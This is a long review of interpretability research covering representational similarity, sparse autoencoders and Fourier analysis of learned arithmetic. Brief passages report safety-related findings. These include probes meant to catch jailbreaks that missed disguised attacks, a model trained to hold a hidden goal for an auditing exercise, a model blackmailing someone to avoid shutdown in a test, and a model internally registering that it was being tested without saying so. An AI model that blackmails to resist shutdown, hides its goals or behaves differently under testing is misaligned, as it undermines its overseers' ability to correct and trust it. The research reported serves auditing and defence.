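In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models could get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Larger models have wider layers, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs, and the more pairs there are, the more likely it is that one scores high by chance.

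To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled analyses exceeded, and rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s was below τ. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

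That conclusion is too strong about the geometry. Shi and colleagues showed that the threshold τ tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair that produced the real maximum. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested. But the trends are fragile. Some families contain only three sizes, and in the BLOOMZ family, changing the normalisation of the activations reversed the trend at the middle layer for both CKA and nearest neighbours.

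Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the evidence from nearest neighbours. In a set of 1,024 assorted pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it, so two models can share them simply because there are no better candidates. When the team searched among 15 million pictures, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both worked with images, or both with text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets, so a larger set does not make agreement impossible. The agreement between vision and language held steady only when the team counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours, about the same proportion as ten in 1,024. The "local" agreement that survived calibration is therefore agreement about broad categories.

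Longer captions narrowed the gap between vision and language models but did not close it. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the gains levelled off at 100–250 words, where agreement reached 83–92% of the level between two vision models by CKA but only 51–58% by RSA. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, so a few coarse distinctions can dominate the score in real models. Agreement also no longer rises as quickly with model ability. Recent language models depart from the original trend when researchers measure ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, though they partly follow it on text-prediction tests.

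In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to show that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. They joined all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects everything, and found that the trees of different models shared more links as the models grew. However, such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the shared links, so the result mostly repeats the evidence from neighbours. The team's other finding is more informative. They weighted each shared link by how closely its length matched across models, and the rise with model size became weaker as they made the matching stricter.

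### Which part of the claim survives

Vision and language models agree on broad categories far more than expected by chance, even after calibration. In the families Huh and colleagues studied, more capable models also agreed more. These findings hold for coarse distinctions under standard preprocessing. The evidence does not support convergence on a single shared representation, because cross-modal agreement on fine distinctions is low and better language models have not raised it. It is unclear whether the overall geometry is slowly converging, because the answer depends on the choice of layers and calibration method.

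The claim that networks converge on a model of reality needs a different kind of evidence. Koepke and colleagues point out that overlapping internet data would be enough to produce agreement on broad categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that measures based on how activations vary together cannot determine what a representation is about. Two networks might group pictures of boats together because both represent boats, or because both represent the water that usually surrounds them, and their similarity score could be the same either way. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test the networks on pictures of boats on land or intervene on the networks themselves.

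## Splitting activations into features with sparse coding

Researchers who want to list what a layer represents without guessing the contents first mostly use sparse coding, because it learns its dictionary of features from unlabelled activations. Probes and similarity scores cannot produce such a list.

### From visual cortex to compressed sensing

Hubel and Wiesel had found that many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field. In 1996 Olshausen and Field offered an explanation. They cut small patches out of photographs of natural scenes and searched for a dictionary that could rebuild every patch from a few entries. Most of the entries looked like short edges at various angles and positions, much like the patterns that make these cells fire, even though edges were not part of the objective. Olshausen and Field could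 check their dictionary against decades of recordings from real cells, but interpretability researchers have no such record for a language model.

Compressed sensing, which Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed in the mid-2000s, recovers a signal from few measurements. Suppose x = Dz, where x holds n measurements, D is a known dictionary and z is an unknown code with more than n entries. Infinitely many codes fit x. But if only a few entries of z are nonzero, often no other code that fits is as sparse. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer's activations are measurements of a sparse code.

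Recovering the right code requires that the data be sums of a few dictionary entries and that the entries overlap little, since two nearly identical entries could replace each other. The problem is harder in interpretability than in compressed sensing because researchers must also learn the dictionary from the same data. *Data-Driven Variational Basis Learning Beyond Neural Networks* (2026) treats learning the dictionary as a separate question that needs stronger assumptions about the data.

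### How many active features the theory allows

We can measure the overlap of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 if they are identical. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two entries, ignoring signs. According to a classical theorem, a code with k active entries is the only one that sparse if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

To see why, suppose two different codes, each with at most k active entries, give the same x. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2k entries that adds up to zero. But fewer than 1 + 1/μ entries overlap too little to cancel out, so if 2k is below that number, the second code can't exist.

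Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions stores 3,200 features. So many directions can't all be at right angles, and a result called the Welch bound gives the smallest coherence they could have:

μ ≥ √((3200 − 100) / (100 × 3199)) ≈ 0.098

Then ½(1 + 1/μ) is about 5.6, so the theorem covers at most 5 active features, even with the best possible arrangement of directions. Among 3,200 random directions, the closest pair typically has an overlap of about 0.5, so the theorem covers only one active feature.

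However, a code can be unique even when the condition fails, because the condition depends only on the worst pair of entries. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses a less demanding condition based on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of entries that can cancel out. A k-sparse code is unique if the spark is greater than 2k. In 100 dimensions, it takes 101 random directions to cancel out, so codes with up to 50 active features are unique. They may still be very hard to find, since nobody can check every combination of 20 entries out of 3,200.

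In practice, recovery seems to worsen gradually as more entries become active. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) tested a small known dictionary for which the theorem's limit was about 2.1 active entries. Below the limit, the learned entries had an average cosine similarity of 0.82–0.94 with the true ones. With about 5 active entries, the average fell to 0.56.

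### The sparse autoencoder

Olshausen and Field ran a separate search for the best code for every image patch. The single step of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is practical for billions of activations:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc and b_enc determine which entries are active. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and b_dec is a constant offset. In the original design f is a ReLU, and training minimises the average over all activations of

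‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This is the general sparse-coding objective with the sum of the entries of z, which are never negative, as the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse. Training could lower the penalty without making z sparser by shrinking z and lengthening the dictionary vectors to match, so researchers usually fix the length of these vectors.

The penalty has an unwanted effect, because it shrinks the entries that should be active as well as removing those that should not. Later designs control sparsity in other ways:

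| Design | Which entries stay active |
|---|---|
| TopK | The k largest on each input |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a whole batch of inputs, so that the number can vary from one input to the next |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold that the autoencoder learns separately for each entry |
| Matryoshka | Usually chosen as in BatchTopK, but smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one must also rebuild the input by themselves |

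*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the single-step encoder is too simple to learn the usual solutions to the sparse coding problem, which are the only ones with practical guarantees of a unique answer. It also notes that researchers know little about whether the dictionaries SAEs learn would meet the conditions for such a guarantee.

The method became popular after Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a one-layer transformer in 2023. In this and other small transformers, researchers found entries for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. These entries were much easier to label than the neurons. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model. These projects showed that the method runs on large models and produces many entries that people can name. The researchers could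 not check the entries against the model's true features, because nobody has a list of them.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, had such a list because they made the data themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and built each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 entries and set to use 20 at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

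When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

TopK succeeded with twenty active features, four times as many as the classical theorem could cover even with the best arrangement, which confirms that features can be recovered beyond the theorem's limit. The other designs had the same data as TopK, so the information needed to find the features was there, and they failed because of how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

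In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about 6% of the activations and others in only about 3 in a million. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all common ones. Missing a rare feature adds very little to the average error, so training does little to correct the omission. This is a serious problem for anyone using an SAE to look for rare behaviour.

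The features in these tests occurred independently, whereas real ones are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active entries, TopK again did best, with an average similarity of 0.64 to the true features, compared with 0.31–0.44 for the others. But on a real language model, TopK did no better than the other designs in comparisons with partly random autoencoders.

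Theorists have proved that SAEs can recover features under certain conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so rare that almost no input contains two of them, but describes its general result as disappointing. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that sufficiently sparse features with little overlap are identifiable even if they outnumber the dimensions and their number is unknown. Applying either theorem to a language model requires knowing that its features meet the conditions, which is hard to check without already having the features.

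### Interpretable entries from random networks

Researchers have no list of true features to check an SAE against, so they often judge it by how well people or language models can describe its entries. Automated tests give a language model a written description of an entry and score the entry by how well the model predicts where it is active. The OpenAI project scored neurons in much the same way.

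Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, the automated interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the scores fell to about chance.

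The control suggests that the interpretable entries come from the text itself. Any given word is rare in text, and the random layers preserve much of the information about which word appeared, so an SAE can find an entry for that word and the entry's description will be correct. A high score is therefore not evidence of learning, even if the SAE describes the random network faithfully.

Trained and random networks do differ in other tests. Bricken's team found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out a difference between language and chess that could explain this. A rare word is a rare input, but a useful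 chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, need not be rare or correspond to any single token, so a random network can't get it directly from its input.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, because most entries responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. This measure is a better sign of learning than the interpretability score, but an entry can respond to many tokens without being abstract, and the noise control had the widest spread.

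### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder's directions and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version they let each dictionary vector move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

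They compared these with a fully trained SAE on several standard tests. One tries to predict a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from the single most useful entry. Another tries to edit one fact without affecting others. For example, it swaps entries so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language people speak there. For BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

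| Version | Variance explained | Concept prediction | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the team's headline comparison, the partly random versions scored 0.87 against the fully trained SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for prediction, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The partly random scores come from the best frozen version on each test, and no single version achieved all three. The frozen dictionary did best of these versions at prediction but was much worse at editing. Across all the models, layers and designs the team tried, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on prediction and 20 of 30 on editing.

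The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because every entry could move a long way towards a real feature. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more to any starting vector, but an entry can be useful without coming that close to a feature. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a new direction, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

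The fully frozen dictionary is the cleaner test. Its vectors had the same covariance as real activations, so they contained some information about the model, but this explains little of its prediction score, because vectors drawn with no such information scored nearly as well (0.67). When a dictionary has 73,728 entries and an encoder trained to use them, some entry will usually correlate with the concept being tested. A prediction score of 0.7 is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own unit for that concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the frozen versions alongside it.

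### Different runs, different dictionaries

In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different dictionary entries if they start from different random weights. This implies that either the activations don't determine a unique dictionary or training doesn't reliably find it. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in vision models, where identical SAEs trained on similar datasets could produce sharply different dictionaries.

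Fel and colleagues proposed restricting every dictionary entry to a weighted average of real activations, which made the dictionaries much more stable across runs. This stability helps researchers reproduce each other's analyses, but a restriction can also make every run give the same wrong answer. Entries that differ between runs may still be meaningful, because if a model has more features than the SAE has entries, two runs could each find a different selection of real features. Researchers need independent evidence for an entry that appears in only one run before they use it in an explanation.

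Some of the disagreement may arise because the features are not single directions. Hindupur and colleagues had shown that each SAE design misses concepts that do not fit its assumptions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* describes three ways straight directions can represent a curved structure, each giving only a partial view. Goodfire uses this to look for groups of entries that together cover the curve.

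### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs, so its decision to cut back on them in March 2025 drew a lot of attention. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if SAEs found the concepts a model uses, they should help with some practical task. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

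The team expected SAEs to do well when the test data differed from the training data, because a probe that reads a few meaningful entries should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that reads the whole activation vector. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to put a harmful passage in capital letters.

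Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 entries fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

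Smith and colleagues note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. If so, the SAE could be describing the model correctly while the linear probe combines many concepts, but the SAE would still fall short as a detector. The linear probe's near-perfect score is also limited evidence, since only two jailbreaks were new, and the probes that DeepMind later tested for Gemini missed over 40% of newly disguised attacks.

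Other teams got similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods matched SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as spotting accidental correlations in a dataset. They report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs' apparent advantages repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare with.

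In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks and decided to measure its work by "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models chosen to track progress towards a safety goal. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations for a given number of active entries. But it could not say how much a given improvement in accuracy mattered, and felt it had learned far more from trying to apply SAEs.

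One commenter on the post objected to the change, arguing that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody could have justified them in advance by their practical impact. agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the turn against SAEs an overcorrection. DeepMind's evidence is strongest against using SAEs to detect a known concept, for which a labelled dataset and a linear probe take fewer resources and work better. DeepMind has much less evidence about using SAEs to find concepts that nobody thought to label, and the team still recommends them for that.

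### Generating hypotheses and auditing models

In 2025 Rajiv Movva and colleagues used SAEs to generate hypotheses about collections of text. To find out what makes people click on headlines, for example, a researcher can train an SAE on a network's representations of the headlines, select the entries that best predict clicks and ask a language model to describe them. The researcher can then test each description on new headlines. This use avoids most of the problems above because the hypothesis is about headlines rather than the network. It can be correct even if the network has no unit corresponding to the entry, and the only consequence of a bad entry is a failed test.

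Researchers also use SAEs to audit models. In an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, one group trained a language model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. SAEs helped them, although searching the training data by meaning also worked well. DeepMind's team counts this among the successes of SAEs, along with the discovery that models internally represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

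Anthropic still uses SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour in its models. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of active entries, many of them about grammar or particular words. Kevin Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. When a chatbot gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the ordinary SAE's strongest entries were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest entry was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the new entries as a full description of a turn in 77% of cases. The new entries were worse for telling one turn from another, with 74% accuracy against the ordinary SAE's 95%, because averaging loses the specific words.

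An auditor also needs to know which features affect behaviour, and the usual labels are a poor guide to this. In Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner studied features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of MLP layers. Two features were active on the word "green" and promoted similar words. When the team asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other did not change the answer. The second feature was connected to later features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and suppressing it changed the answer when the team asked about the code for green.

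The team then collected ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one changed the model's answer, and asked a language model to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, the ranking model scored 0.46 when given only top examples. Adding the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.36. The team chose difficult groups on purpose, but auditors face the same difficulty. In a test where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when the team strengthened it.

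A newer method uses an autoencoder without a dictionary, so it does not assume that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description can read well and still be false. The team checked its main findings with other methods.

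Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from the aim that first made SAEs attractive. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully explaining networks by splitting them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

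## Finding algorithms with Fourier analysis

Fourier analysis, which engineers use to study sound and other signals, has a fixed dictionary of waves, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn its dictionary from the activations. Researchers used Fourier analysis to produce one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, although the network was tiny and did only one kind of addition.

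The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of n numbers as a sum of waves. The wave with frequency k completes k cycles over the length of the list, so its period is n/k. For a list of 113 numbers, the transform gives a constant and the sizes of a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies. Any list can be written exactly as such a sum, so the result is informative only when a few waves are enough, because a random list needs nearly all of them.

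### A network that adds by rotating

In addition modulo 113, the numbers start again at 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock do after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but kept failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

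The team began with the embeddings. Each embedding dimension gives a list of 113 values, one for each number, and the Fourier transforms of these lists had non-negligible components at only six frequencies. The rest of the network made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The network therefore stores a number a mainly as cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where w = 2πk/113, for a few values of k.

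Adding two angles requires products of sines and cosines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights read just ten directions in the MLP activations, two for each frequency. Along one of the directions for frequency 14, the activations were roughly 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), very close to a multiple of the formula. The other nine directions matched their formulas about as well. The output weights then combine these values with cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c, which gives c a score proportional to

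cos(w(a + b − c))

A weighted sum of five such terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

Take a = 50 and b = 80. Their sum is 130, so the right answer is c = 17. At frequency 14, each step of 1 is a turn of about 44.6°. Leaving out full turns, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°, and the two angles add up to 38.2°. The number 17 is also at 38.2°, so its score is cos(0°) = 1. But 25 is at 35.0°, only 3.2° away, and scores 0.998. Every frequency has two rivals this close, because 113 is prime and the 113 numbers spread evenly around the circle. The rivals differ from one frequency to the next, however, so adding the scores separates them from the right answer. With equal weights, the totals are:

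| Candidate answer | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 5 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 1 or 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |
| 16 or 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 2.59.

### Evidence that the network uses these frequencies

Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the output scores one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. Networks with other depths and other prime moduli gave broadly similar results.

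The team used the same removals to follow how the network changed during training. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies, so it shows how well the rotation method works by itself. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and shows how well the network does on its training pairs without that method. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised pairs and the key frequencies played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, although accuracy on new pairs barely moved. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. The two measures do not explain when the jump will happen, which researchers have tried to do with theories borrowed from physics, and they can be computed only once the final frequencies are known.

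*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how neurons come to specialise in one frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The paper proves that, in a simplified network, the frequency with the largest starting size and the best match between input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the rest. Each neuron's answer is still noisy, but neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread phases (peak positions), so their errors largely cancel.

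The finding that these networks add using a few frequencies has held up well, but how they carry out the multiplication is less certain. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) points out that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate that step.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that the same frequencies can serve a different procedure. They called the method of adding angles the clock. In the alternative, the pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network only needs to find out which thin slice of the disc the average falls in. This takes absolute values instead of products, and ReLU neurons can compute those easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score becomes

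|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The new factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. At frequency 14, it is 0.63 for 50 and 80 but only 0.014 for 50 and 54, because 50 and 54 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their average is close to the centre. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies so that a pair of inputs with a factor near zero at one frequency can have a larger factor at another. It also needs them to separate rival answers.

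Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%. The scores of a network with ordinary attention did not show the dependence on a − b. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used no circles at all. A Fourier transform of the embeddings alone could not have distinguished the clock from the pizza.

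In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction between "clock" and "pizza" networks. They analysed trained networks that Zhong's team had released and found that the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same disc in both kinds, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in each. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. This is good evidence that the first step is the same, but the networks' output scores differed in Zhong's tests, so the later steps may differ.

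McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) give a more abstract account that covers both in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compare the procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of neighbours on its own circle, such as 9, 17 and 25 at frequency 14, and the network finds the number that all the sets share. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. With a modulus of 113 and four random frequencies, there is at least a 50% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. This account fits a wide range of networks, partly because it doesn't specify how each one does the arithmetic.

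### The dispute over other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. For such groups, the counterparts of waves are irreducible representations, which assign each operation a matrix so that combining operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks trained on other groups multiply these matrices.

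*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studied the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. It argued that the networks instead track cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of operations, such as the even and the odd rearrangements. Functions that are constant on suitable cosets also concentrate on a few representations, so the two explanations predict similar Fourier results and similar damage from removing the main components. This is a case of the non-identifiability described earlier.

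In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined parts of both accounts and found structure that both had missed. They also introduced a stricter test. If an explanation is right, a program should be able to use it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network faster than by trying every input. For rearrangements of five objects, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to try every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55%, either the new explanation is incomplete or the proof method is too weak.

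### Number features in language models

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, but the last digit of a number repeats every 10, and whether it is even or odd repeats every 2. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260 and found strong components with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They then filtered out the fast waves (short periods) or the slow ones:

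| Removed from | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the low-frequency components from the MLP layers often left the model's answers off by 10, 50 or 100, while removing the high-frequency components from the attention layers caused errors of less than 6. The low-frequency components give the approximate size of the answer, and the high-frequency ones determine its last digit. The same architecture trained only on addition had no such components and reached 94.4% accuracy. In a smaller model trained only on addition, keeping the number embeddings from general training raised accuracy from 54% to 100%.

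Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They described each number as a point on a helix, with a straight line for size and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing a model's activation for a number with the fitted helix reproduced most of the real activation's effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the result was not just due to the helix's flexibility. On some tasks other than addition, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the same size. They believe the models use the clock method, but could not show how the models compute the rotated helix.

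A rival account describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". According to the summary in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), separate neurons respond to numbers in a certain range, with a certain remainder or with a certain digit pattern, and their combined output gives the answer. This overlaps with the Fourier account, since a neuron that responds to a certain remainder is periodic, but the two accounts differ on whether the neurons together carry out one general method.

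*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model uses one method across different tasks. It also shows that the shape of a model's representations can be a misleading guide to its algorithm. To answer "what month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, then converts 14 into February. It does not rotate around a circle, even though it represents the months on one. When the team copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The same 28 neurons in one layer do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Directions the team found using only addition problems could also change the model's answers about months, although the team had to make the waves ten times larger than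 normal.

Peaks in a Fourier spectrum are much weaker evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had a larger peak at period 10, but a linear probe predicted a number's last digit from them no better than chance. The probe scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A peak shows that the average embeddings for different last digits differ, but the individual embeddings may vary so much that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues therefore criticise studies that infer modular structure from spectra, including the one by Nanda and colleagues. The criticism matters less for that study, because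 removing the frequencies destroyed the network's performance.

The finding that periodic features help language models add has held up mainly for short sums in which each number fits in one token.

### Why waves were the right coordinates

If we add s to one input of a modular sum, the answer also moves by s. The task has this symmetry whatever network learns it. Under such a shift, a cosine turns into a mixture of itself and the sine of the same frequency:

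cos(w(a + s)) = cos(ws)cos(wa) − sin(ws)sin(wa)

Shifting a wave does not change its frequency, so waves split the problem into separate two-dimensional pieces. In most other coordinates, a shift mixes everything together. This can be worked out before training a network. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proved a related result: under certain conditions, if a network's output does not change under the operations of a finite group, its weights contain that group's Fourier transform.

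Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, tested whether symmetry predicts what a network learns. For rearrangements of five objects, they calculated in advance that the embeddings should end up in one of two 16-dimensional subspaces of a 120-dimensional space. After normal training, the median network had 90.5% of its embeddings' squared size in one of these subspaces. When they confined the embeddings and output weights to such a subspace from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. When they gave the network only whether each rearrangement was even or odd, its accuracy could not exceed 1 in 60, a limit they had also calculated in advance.

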